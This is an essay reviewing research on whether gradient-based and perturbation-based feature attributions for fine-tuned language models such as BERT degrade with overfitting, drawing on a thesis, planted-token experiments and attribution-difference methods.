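Fayyaz and colleagues also repeated the gradient × input measurement after every epoch. On FEVER, overlap and accuracy rose together, with correlations of 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Still, a correlation of 0.97 makes it unlikely that overlap fell late in training while accuracy held steady. On MedicalBios the correlations were weaker, and for Llama-2 the correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

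In the same study, Fayyaz and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they masked the top-scored words and counted how often the predicted label flipped. For gradient × input on Llama-2, the flip rate on e-SNLI rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 46% after. Before fine-tuning, however, masking the entire input flipped none of Llama-2's predictions, so no explanation could have done well, and the rise can't be read as a huge gain in faithfulness.

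On MedicalBios, the flip rate fell for all three models after fine-tuning, from 37% to 17% for Llama-2. But masking the words that people had marked also flipped fewer predictions, 20% instead of 50%. Those words were the same before and after, so at least part of the fall must come from the model's predictions becoming harder to change by masking words. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more of the text, so it could make the same prediction from the remaining words.

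Fine-tuning can also change whether masked text is out-of-distribution for a model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked high-scoring words in news articles and counted the result as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original articles. At most 1.5% of the masked texts were out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned version of Gemma, compared with 86% to 98% for the instruction-tuned version, depending on the attribution method. Flips before and after fine-tuning may therefore have different causes, so I would put more weight on the overlap scores when comparing the two.

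### From one epoch to five

Bartička's experiment starts later, with models already fine-tuned on their task, because BERT's final classification layer begins with random weights and so gives no useful starting point before fine-tuning. Bartička fine-tuned BERT-base on the film-review data for one, two, four and five epochs, and reused the three-epoch models from the main experiments. The experiment measures top-1 overlap with the human word ratings on sentences of at least ten words and, as before, includes only correct and confident predictions.

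The table shows the main results. The last column is the standard deviation across five three-epoch models from the thesis's main experiments, a rough measure of how much a score varies between training runs.

| Method | 1 epoch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard deviation at 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.006 |
| Gradient × input | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.013 |
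| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.243 | 0.216 | 0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.018 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 samples | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| SmoothGrad × input, 100 samples | 0.409 | 0.360 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.321 | 0.010 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.339 | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.021 |
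| KernelSHAP, 100 masks | 0.329 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.012 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 masks | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.406 | 0.011 |
| Random scores | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.004 |

Out of 1,000 sentences, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps would find the word people ranked most important in 340 after one epoch of fine-tuning and in 242 after five, a drop of 98. The drop would be 88 for SmoothGrad × input, 81 for Chefer and colleagues' method, and seven for KernelSHAP with 500 masks.

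The timing of the decline differs between methods. SmoothGrad × input drops most between the first and second epochs, then declines slowly. Integrated Gradients holds up reasonably well until the third epoch and drops sharply at the fourth. It also needs more steps as fine-tuning continues. Going from 50 to 100 steps adds 0.002 after one epoch and 0.026 after five. Bartička takes this as a sign that the gradient had begun to oscillate along the path from the baseline, which makes the integral harder to approximate.

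Plain gradients and plain SmoothGrad show no clear decline, but both started much closer to random scores than to KernelSHAP, so they had little room to decline. Gradient × input also started low, and it lost about half of its lead over random scores.

Which family looks better therefore depends on how long the model has been fine-tuned. After one epoch, SmoothGrad × input performs about as well as KernelSHAP with 500 masks, and Integrated Gradients is slightly ahead of KernelSHAP with 100 masks. After five epochs, even KernelSHAP with 100 masks beats every gradient-based method in the experiment.

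### How far to trust the decline

The thesis reports neither standard deviations for the epoch results nor the number of models used for each column. Each column may come from a single model. In the three-epoch column, Chefer and colleagues' method scores 0.293 and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps scores 0.314, while their five-model averages in the main experiments are 0.265 and 0.290. The figures would match if the column averaged the same five models.

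If each column comes from a single model, two runs of the same length would typically differ by chance by about 1.4 times the standard deviation. For Integrated Gradients that is 0.025, and the fall from the first epoch to the fifth is nearly four times as large. The fall is about six times the difference expected by chance for SmoothGrad × input, not quite three times for Chefer and colleagues' method, and only about twice for gradient × input. KernelSHAP's change is less than half the expected difference. These comparisons assume that runs vary as much at one or five epochs as at three, which nobody has checked, and overfitted models could well vary more.

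The rows are also not fully independent, because every method in a column explains the same model. One unlucky five-epoch model could lower the scores of several gradient-based methods at once. Integrated Gradients scores low at both four and five epochs, which is some evidence against this, but it comes from only two models.

So the decline in the three strongest gradient-based methods is probably real for this model and dataset, but it is unclear how far it generalizes. The experiment uses one model size and one task. It reports only top-1 overlap, so it is also unclear whether the rest of the ranking suffered as much as the top word. KernelSHAP is the only perturbation-based method in the thesis, so its stability does not show that occlusion or LIME would also hold steady.

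### Long training without overfitting

Bartička attributes the decline to overfitting, but overfitting increased with the number of epochs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The loss curves for the sentiment models support his explanation, but they stop at three epochs, just before the largest drop for Integrated Gradients.

Bartička's thesis offers a little more evidence from three models fine-tuned to assign topics to Czech news articles: Czert, a Czech BERT the same size as BERT-base, for 10 epochs; a small Czech model for 12; and a compact multilingual model for 14. None of them overfitted. Bartička compared the explanations with the keywords that the news agency had attached to each article, keeping only those strongly associated with the topic. The score is the share of an article's keywords that appear among the five highest-ranked words in the explanation.

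| Model | Epochs | Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | SmoothGrad × input, 100 samples | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czert | 10 | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.057 |
| Small Czech model | 12 | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.054 |
| Multilingual model | 14 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.104 |

These scores are respectable because an article contains about six different keywords on average and the method makes only five guesses. Integrated Gradients did as well with 20 steps as with 100 on all three models, so they did not show the growing need for steps seen in the overfitted BERT-base.

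Training for ten or more epochs evidently does not ruin gradient-based explanations by itself. The comparison is loose, though, because the articles are much longer than the review sentences and the keywords are a different kind of standard. Bartička also scored each Czech model only at the end of training, so Czert's explanations might have been even better after three epochs.

Overfitting does not always ruin explanations. The smallest sentiment model, BERT-mini, also overfitted, but after three epochs Integrated Gradients scored 0.414 on it, close to KernelSHAP's 0.423. The effect may depend on the model's size or on how badly it overfits. To separate these factors, researchers could train models for the same number of epochs with and without a measure against overfitting, such as more training data, and score the explanations after each epoch.

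The amount of data may also explain why Fayyaz and colleagues saw improvement over ten epochs while Bartička saw decline over five. On e-SNLI and FEVER, their ten epochs of 5,000 examples total 50,000, fewer than the 61,647 in Bartička's first epoch. Their models were also much larger, and LoRA trains far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning does. They report accuracy but not held-out loss, so we cannot tell whether any of their models overfitted. Both studies may have measured parts of the same curve, which rises while the model learns the task and falls once it overfits. Testing this guess would take one model, scored from before fine-tuning until well into overfitting.

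### Measuring how much explanations move

Overlap needs human labels at every step. A cheaper option is to ask only how much the attributions change from one epoch to the next. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, calls this explanation drift. The method keeps a fixed set of texts and computes the attributions E for each text x after every epoch t, ignoring their signs. Then

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(Eₜ(x), Eₜ₋₁(x))

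where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average of dₜ(x) over the texts is the drift Dₜ. Suppose that a model ranks the words of a four-word review in the order "dull", "lifeless", "film", "a", and that an epoch later the first two have changed places. The correlation is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. Because the signs are gone, a word that switches from supporting the verdict to opposing it, with the same strength, causes no drift at all.

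Dhayalkar fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small relatives of BERT, for five epochs on film-review sentiment and on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Dhayalkar ran each combination of model and task with three random seeds and computed attributions with gradient × input on 500 validation texts. Attribution drift fell early in training and then stayed low.

The paper summarises each run by its "Reasoning Stabilization Point", the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window is no higher than a threshold τ. With a window of two epochs,

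stabilization point = the smallest t for which (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁) / 2 ≤ τ, where τ = median(D₂, …, D₅)

The point was epoch 3 in every run. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attributions stabilize early, but by definition the point is epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily.

Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If each is smaller than the one before, their median is the average of the middle two, (D₃ + D₄)/2. The window starting at epoch 2 averages (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is higher than the median, so epoch 2 fails. The window starting at epoch 3 averages (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals the median, so epoch 3 passes.

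The threshold is computed from the run itself, so the size of the drift does not affect the stabilisation point. Drift values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 indicate that attributions are settling down, while values of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 indicate that they are hardly settling at all, yet both put the point at epoch 3. With steadily falling drift, the point would be at epoch 5 in a nine-epoch run and epoch 6 in an eleven-epoch run. If every drift value in the window had to be below the median, rather than just their average, the five-epoch answer would always be 4. The "3.0" for all runs therefore does not show when explanations stabilise. A fixed threshold, such as a drift of 0.1, would at least allow the answer to vary.

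The drift curves are still informative, but low drift may mean that the model now relies on stable evidence or just that its weights are changing less per epoch. Low drift also doesn't show that the attributions are good. In Bartička's experiment, the top word from gradient × input on BERT-base matched people's top word in only about one sentence in ten.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with a similar measure. It scores reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the expected change in an explanation, for example between successive checkpoints, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect 1. On its benchmark of images, time series and tabular data, gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable. Measures of overall statistical dependence, such as mutual information, scored among the most reliable, but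 they do not explain individual predictions.

A single drift value also hides which words gained attribution and which lost it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* keeps that detail by subtracting each token's Integrated Gradients score before fine-tuning from its score afterward.

In this 2026 paper's worked example, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but the score for "mild" had increased the most during fine-tuning. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned model would have missed this.

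### Watching a planted shortcut

Changes in attribution are easier to interpret when we know what the model is supposed to be learning. In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a special token matching the label to the start of each training text with a probability of 0.8, and left the validation texts clean. After every epoch, Dhayalkar measured the token's share of the total attribution on 200 training texts that contained one.

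This share peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions can expose a shortcut that accuracy hides. The best validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without planted tokens, but a developer who did not know about the shortcut would have no clean run to compare with, so accuracy would still hide the shortcut in practice.

The smaller share after the peak is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model relied less on the token or that gradient × input had become worse at detecting it. That method did poorly at finding planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT. Dhayalkar also reports no accuracy check like theirs to confirm that the model used the shortcut, so the attribution share is the only evidence of how much the model relied on the token.

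An earlier study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), altered the training data so that a model could become more accurate only by relying more on a planted feature. The share of attribution on that feature should then rise with test accuracy from epoch to epoch. It rose most consistently for SHAP when the planted feature was a watermark. For other methods and features the rise was slight or noisy, although the models' growing accuracy showed that they were using the planted features. Attributions can therefore fail to reflect a change in the model even while it is still learning, long before overfitting becomes a concern.

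### Checkpoints of a larger model

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed look at a larger model in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion parameters, through the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This training, which is broader than fine-tuning for one task, starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

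In each test case, the model failed to follow an instruction. For instance, if a prompt forbids commas, the model fails when it scores a comma higher than a word such as "and". Tan and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for the wrong and the right token and divided it among the words of the prompt and the answer so far. They used AttnLRP, a relevance method that can be computed with a modified gradient × input. A positive value means a word pushed the model towards the mistake.

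They collected the failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning and computed attributions for the same cases at later checkpoints. The largest drop came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another followed between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both came mostly from the task description and the answer so far, which pushed less towards the mistake. The influence of the instruction shifted more gradually. Training on pairs of answers moved the influence of all three parts further in the same direction, and reinforcement learning added little.

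Tan and colleagues read this as evidence that training corrects failures through systematic changes in what the model relies on. But some of the pattern would appear even if the model had merely fluctuated, because they chose cases it got wrong at step 1,000, and its preference for the wrong token was likely to be smaller at any other checkpoint. The attributions also divide up that preference, so they tend to fall when it does, and the two did fall at about the same times.

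The study measures how attributions change but does not test whether they remain accurate. Like the work of Dhayalkar and of Fayyaz and colleagues, it leaves out perturbation-based methods. The evidence that KernelSHAP remains stable while gradient-based methods decline still comes from BERT-base fine-tuned on film reviews for five epochs.

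## Has the explanation got worse, or has the model changed?

When gradient-based scores agree less with people's choices of important words, the scores may be inaccurate, or they may be correct because the overfitted model now relies on different words. Suppose Integrated Gradients scores "dull" highest in "a dull, lifeless film" after one epoch and "film" highest after five. If the model has memorised training reviews in which "film" happened to go with a negative label, "film" may be the word the model relies on, even though overlap with the human ratings has fallen. A developer would need a better attribution method if the scores are inaccurate, but a better model if they are correct.

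Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show how easily a worse explanation and a changed model get confused. They trained BERT-base to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. An attribution that gave the question almost no weight would look absurd to a person, but it could still accurately describe how this model chose its answers.

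They also built a two-part sentiment classifier. The first part selects 20% of the words in a review, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so they knew which words could have determined the label. They then replaced about 10% of the words in each review with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the reviews, this produced a version in which the classifier selected an entirely different set of words. The same label can therefore rest on different evidence. If this happens when one model is given two near-identical inputs, it can also happen when two checkpoints are given the same input.

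### Models do change what they rely on

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured such a change without using attributions. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences to judge whether the second follows from the first. Models often learn to answer yes whenever the two share most of their words. This works for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but not for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Bandel and colleagues tested the models on pairs with many shared words, half of which the shortcut gets right. These are the median accuracies of BERT-base over six runs:

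| Test pairs | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation set | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | 3.6% | 43.5% |

The model came to rely much less on the shortcut, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed. Its accuracy on these pairs stayed close to guessing, averaging about 50% across the two halves after one epoch and 53% after six. BERT-large did better, rising from 59% to 75%.

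*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found a similar delay on the same task. Average accuracy levelled off around epoch 5, but accuracy on the rare examples that contradict the shortcut kept rising until about epoch 10.

Bartička's models could well have relied on different evidence in the fifth epoch than in the first, which would not necessarily be worse. Because the human ratings ignore context, a model that learned to give more weight to "not" or "too" would overlap less with them while getting better at reading reviews.

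### KernelSHAP as a control

The best evidence against this possibility is that KernelSHAP's overlap barely changed. Bartička applied KernelSHAP to the same models and scored it against the same ratings. If the models had come to rely on words that people would not choose, its overlap should also have dropped, but it fell by only 0.007 between one epoch and five, compared with 0.098 for Integrated Gradients. If both methods respond equally to a change in the model's evidence, the remaining 0.091 comes from Integrated Gradients getting worse.

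The comparison also controls for changes in the set of test sentences and flaws in the ratings, since both affect KernelSHAP as much as Integrated Gradients.

Ju and colleagues would object to using one attribution method as the standard for another, as critics of deletion tests do. But KernelSHAP is used here only as a control, so it need not be right about every word, as long as a large change in the model would have changed its score.

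Noise from the random masks could hide part of a real fall. But even if it hid half of a fall of 0.098, the measured fall would still be 0.049, about three times the difference expected by chance between two training runs.

After five epochs of fine-tuning, doubling the number of Integrated Gradients steps from 50 to 100 raises the score by 0.026. Both calculations explain the same model, so a change in what the model relies on cannot account for the difference. At least that part of the 50-step method's low score is approximation error.

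### What the control could miss

KernelSHAP and gradient-based methods do not respond equally to every change in a model. KernelSHAP only uses the model's output when each word is fully present or fully replaced. Integrated Gradients also depends on what happens in between. Let a and b run from 0 (baseline) to 1 (the actual word), and suppose that fine-tuning turns the first of these models into the second:

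f₁(a, b) = ab

f₂(a, b) = a²b

Both models give 1 when the two words are present and 0 when either is missing, so KernelSHAP gives each word ½ in both. Integrated Gradients also gives each word ½ for f₁. For f₂, the derivatives along the path (α, α) are 2α² and α², which integrate to ⅔ and ⅓, so the first word now ranks higher.

Whether the model's evidence has changed depends on what one wants to know. If the question is which words were necessary for the verdict, the answer is the same for both models, because no real text contains two-thirds of a word. In that sense, KernelSHAP's attributions are right to stay the same. But the difference would matter to someone studying how the network computes its answer.

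Ju and colleagues describe two deliberate attacks that make gradient-based and perturbation-based scores disagree more drastically. One adds a component that leaves the predictions unchanged but produces large gradients at chosen tokens, which corrupts gradient-based scores. The other detects altered texts and passes them to an unrelated model, so perturbation-based methods explain that model instead of the original. These attacks differ from overfitting, but they show that either kind of score can fail to reflect how the model handles the original text.

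The second attack exaggerates a real weakness of KernelSHAP, whose samples are themselves out-of-distribution. KernelSHAP's scores might therefore have stayed steady because the model's response to damaged text stayed the same, even if its response to intact reviews changed. But at every epoch, KernelSHAP's top word matched people's top word about seven times as often as random scores did, so its scores can't have been mostly an artefact of damaged text.

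Top-1 overlap is also too coarse to show all changes. After five epochs, KernelSHAP with 500 masks picked a different top word from people in about 59% of sentences. In those sentences, its top word could have changed from one wrong word to another without affecting the score. Gains in some sentences could also have cancelled losses in others. It would be better to compare KernelSHAP's rankings at epochs one and five for each sentence. The archive submitted with Bartička's thesis contains the attributions, so if these include the epoch experiment, anyone could make the comparison without training a model.

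Given these gaps, the evidence the models use may have changed somewhat. But a change big enough to explain the whole decline would have to affect three gradient-based methods and barely affect KernelSHAP. More likely, most of the decline comes from the gradient-based methods getting worse, at least for this model and dataset.

### An experiment that would decide

To tell whether the explanation has got worse or the model has changed, researchers would need to know which words the model relies on at every epoch. Planted tokens make this possible. One could fine-tune BERT-base on film reviews as Bartička did, add copies of some reviews with a token "#0" or "#1" that gives the label, and save a checkpoint after each of, say, eight epochs. Five random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs, and the loss on held-out reviews would show when overfitting begins.

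At each checkpoint, a swap test would then measure reliance directly: exchange "#0" and "#1" in a test review and see whether the predicted label flips. The model has seen both tokens in training, so the altered review is no stranger than the original. Both families of methods would score the same reviews, and the researchers would record how often each method ranked the planted token first and what share of the total attribution it received. The main possible outcomes are:

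| Flips in the swap test | Token's score from Integrated Gradients | Token's score from KernelSHAP | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Steady | Integrated Gradients has got worse |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | Both methods have got worse |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | The model relies less on the token |
| Fall | Falls | Steady | KernelSHAP has missed a change in the model |

Three additions would make the result harder to dispute. A token that always predicts the right label may stay useful however much the model overfits, so in some runs it should be wrong in perhaps 10% of the copies. The model could then fit its training data completely only by memorising the exceptions. In other runs, the researchers could relabel the copies at random from the fourth epoch on. The model should then stop relying on the token, and KernelSHAP's score for it should fall if KernelSHAP is a fair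 control. Finally, repeating the experiment with models trained by Hase and colleagues' method to handle shortened texts would show whether KernelSHAP's steadiness depends on unusual inputs.

Dhayalkar did follow a planted token from epoch to epoch, but only with gradient × input and without an independent test of reliance. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, come closer in other respects. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, changing words such as "she" and "her". BERT had to identify the version, so only the changed words carried information about the label. They trained five models for each of several training schemes and tested both families of methods, including KernelSHAP. Their score is the share of attribution that falls on the changed words:

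mass accuracy = Σ sⱼhⱼ

where the scores sⱼ add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for a changed word and 0 for any other. If a sentence has two changed words and the method puts 0.9 on one of them and nothing on the other, it still scores 0.9. This is deliberate, since a model may need only one of the words.

Wilming and colleagues varied which layers they trained, rather than the number of epochs. When they changed all the gendered words in a sentence, explanations scored better for models with trained embeddings and a trained final layer than for models whose attention layers were also fine-tuned, though both kinds were over 99% accurate. The researchers attribute low scores partly to gender bias left over from pretraining, but an attribution method that misrepresents the model would also lower the scores. In one sentence, gradient × input gave a high score to "she" for a model with retrained embeddings,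 and to "Bella" for one with fine-tuned attention layers. Knowing which words carry information in the data is not enough to tell whether the second model used "Bella", but swapping it for another name would show this.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

For deployed models, where nobody has planted any tokens, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose to make the change itself the thing to explain. The simplest way is the subtraction already described:

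Δᵢ = scoreᵢ(after) − scoreᵢ(before)

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) had already done this for simpler models, such as random forests, and checked whether differences in attribution matched differences in behaviour.

Subtracting one score from another removes the method's error only if the error is the same in both. If each score is the token's true contribution plus an error, Δᵢ is the change in the contribution plus the change in the error. If overfitting makes Integrated Gradients less accurate, the error changes, and Δᵢ includes both the change in the model and the change in the explanation's accuracy.

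Ciaperoni and colleagues also use a placebo model, which they fine-tune from the same starting point with the same settings but without the ingredient under study. In their experiment that ingredient was harmful medical advice, which played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking timely care. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on it, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The placebo for the main experiment learned from correct medical advice. They used 150 prompts asking for medical advice, 93 of which described urgent situations, and counted how often the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, recommended urgent care in those 93:

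| Model | Recommends urgent care | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | 10.8% | −18.3 (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Placebo, fine-tuned on correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 (−4.3 to +18.3) |

Medical fine-tuning as such did not make the model less cautious. The harmful content did.

The earlier example, in which "mild" gained more attribution than "headache", comes from the model trained on harmful advice. "Mild" gained the most with all three random seeds, which fits a model that has learned to play down symptoms. However, Ciaperoni and colleagues did not measure the attribution difference for the placebo, so training on correct advice might also have increased the attribution of "mild", since the severity of a symptom matters there too. They used the placebo only for the urgent-care rate and for activation patching,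 in which they replaced the harmful model's internal state at one layer with the original model's. This raised the harmful model's urgent-care rate to 22.6%, but the same patch did not significantly raise the placebo's.

Another of their tests shows how a placebo can change a conclusion. They added "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the model trained on harmful advice hardly responded. A placebo trained on creative writing did not respond significantly either, and the two fine-tuned models differed by only 3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5. This comparison removes the grounds for blaming the harmful advice, though the interval is too wide to prove that the advice made no difference.

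Ciaperoni and colleagues call attribution differences "primarily correlational". The differences suggest a change in how the model uses its input, but they don't establish what caused the change in behaviour. A behavioural test could follow up the "mild" result by replacing "mild" with "severe" in many prompts and comparing the effect on urgent-care advice in the original, harmful and placebo models.

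A control for overfitting would train the one-epoch checkpoint for the same number of further steps, but on new reviews instead of repeated ones. If the Integrated Gradients scores shifted equally in both models, the cause would be the extra training, whereas a shift only in the model trained on repeated reviews would point to overfitting. A swap test would still be needed to show whether the model had also changed which parts of a review it relies on.

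## Why would overfitting harm gradients more than perturbations?

Fine-tuning trains a model's outputs, not its derivatives. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the training texts, so two models can agree on every text and still have very different gradients. Take a model that gives two words equal weight, where a and b run from 0 (baseline) to 1 (the actual word):

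f(a, b) = (a + b) / 2

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP all give each word a score of ½. Suppose that further training adds a small ripple:

f(a, b) = (a + b) / 2 + 0.01 · sin(100(a − b))

The ripple changes no output by more than 0.01, and it doesn't change the outputs on the baseline or the full input. But its derivative with respect to a is cos(100(a − b)), which equals 1 wherever a = b, and its derivative with respect to b is −1 there. Gradient × input now gives the words 1½ and −½. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because a = b along its whole path. These scores are exact, so more integration steps would not change them, and a completeness check would not flag them because they still sum to 1. KernelSHAP gives 0.495 and 0.505.

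Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a general version of this protection in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If no output of a model changes by more than δ, the vector of its d Shapley values moves by at most 2√d · δ in Euclidean distance. The ripple shows that gradients have no such guarantee. This worst-case bound does not prove that KernelSHAP had to stay stable in Bartička's experiment, because four extra epochs could change some outputs a good deal.

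The example also does not show that overfitting creates ripples in a language model. Researchers have proposed or implied several mechanisms, which would produce different patterns in the epoch results.

### Overconfidence

Overfitted classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A model with two classes computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, z₁ and z₂, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With z = z₁ − z₂, the probability of the first class is

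p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Differentiating gives dp/dz = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z))² = p(1 − p), so by the chain rule

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 to about 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999. Bartička differentiated the probability rather than the logit, so this factor affects the thesis's gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scores.

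At a single input, the factor is the same for every token, so it shrinks all the scores without changing their order. Overconfidence should therefore not lower top-1 overlap for gradient × input, because that overlap depends only on the order. The overlap did fall for this method, but the fall may be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence against overconfidence as the cause.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad combine gradients from many inputs with different values of p. If a model classifies 99 of 100 noisy copies of a review with a probability of 0.999, their factors p(1 − p) add up to about 0.1. If the remaining copy lowers the probability to 0.5, its factor is 0.25, so it counts for more than the other 99 together. In effect, SmoothGrad then averages over far fewer copies than its user thinks.

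If this happened more as fine-tuning went on, adding copies should have helped more after five epochs than after one. Instead, going from 20 to 100 copies raised the overlap of SmoothGrad × input by 0.042 after one epoch and by only 0.020 after five. The factor does change the weights, but there is no evidence that it caused the decline, and this result suggests it did not. Recomputing the scores from z instead of p would settle whether it did, since z does not carry the factor.

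### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated Gradients is supposed to solve saturation by collecting gradients where the output is still changing. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* by splitting the path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change and computing the attributions from each part separately. They attributed the logit, using 2,500 ImageNet pictures, three image classifiers and 200 steps.

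| Network | Share of path before the split | Size of late attributions relative to early ones | Similarity of early and late | Similarity of late and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

Size here is the L2 norm, and similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for attributions that point in the same direction. The late part of the path accounts for only a tenth of the change in output but contributes more to the attributions than the early part. This is consistent with completeness because large positive and negative scores can cancel, as the ripple's +1 and −1 do.

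The late attributions were also worse. Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early attributions, 0.157 with the late ones and 0.249 with ordinary Integrated Gradients. The three methods came in the same order for the other two networks.

Later work describes the same weakness differently. For one image in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradient stayed large throughout. *IDGI* (2023) traces the noise to the direction of each step. Part of the gradient points in a direction along which the output does not change, but the method still includes that part in the attribution. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a transformer's output to its layers, calls this "sensitivity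 without response" and locates it in parts of the representation space that training constrains only weakly.

Saturation has thus been shown to add noise to Integrated Gradients, at least for images. But none of these studies varied the length of training. For saturation to explain the epoch results, its contribution would have to grow as a model overfits, and in Bartička's models the factor p(1 − p) works against that. If the model becomes more confident on a flat stretch, with p going from 0.95 to 0.999, the weight of that stretch falls by a factor of almost 50. Unless the logit's own gradient grew just as fast, saturation should have done less damage after five epochs than after one. Miglani and colleagues make the same point more cautiously, noting that a softmax can mute saturated gradients when the output approaches 1 but does not do so in general.

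### Missing a sharp rise

With too few steps, Integrated Gradients can miss a sharp change in the output between two points on its path. Suppose that the output rises along the path as

F(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−200(α − 0.525)))

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The output climbs from 1% to 99% within 4.6% of the path. The true integral of its derivative is 1. Bartička used the trapezoid rule, which adds up the derivative at evenly spaced points, with half weight for the two ends, and multiplies by the spacing. With 20 intervals the spacing is 0.05, so the whole rise fits between the points at 0.50 and 0.55. The derivative at each of them is about 1.33, and elsewhere it is practically zero. The rule returns 2 × 1.33 × 0.05, or about 0.13.

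If the rise is centred at 0.5 instead, one point lands exactly on the steepest part, where the derivative is 50, and the rule returns 50 × 0.05, or about 2.5. With a hundred intervals, the error falls to about 0.2% in both cases. If the slope parameter is 10 instead of 200, 20 intervals are accurate to within 0.001.

An error of this kind changes the ranking only if the gradient also changes direction along the path. If it always points the same way, every token's score gets multiplied by the same 0.13 or 2.5. But suppose that one word causes a sharp rise worth 0.6, centred at 0.525, and another causes a gentle rise worth about 0.39. With 20 intervals, the first word scores 0.08 and the second 0.39, so the wrong word comes out on top. The scores would then sum to about 0.47 when the output changed by 0.99, which a completeness check would catch. Bartička does not report such a check for the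 epoch experiment, but the thesis does give the overlap for three numbers of steps:

| Epochs | Gain from 20 to 50 steps | Gain from 50 to 100 steps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.037 |

The gain from the last doubling of steps rises with every epoch, but the total gain from 20 to 100 steps does not. Overlap fell by 0.090 between the first and fifth epochs with 20 steps and by 0.098 with 100 steps, so using five times as many steps did not reduce the decline.

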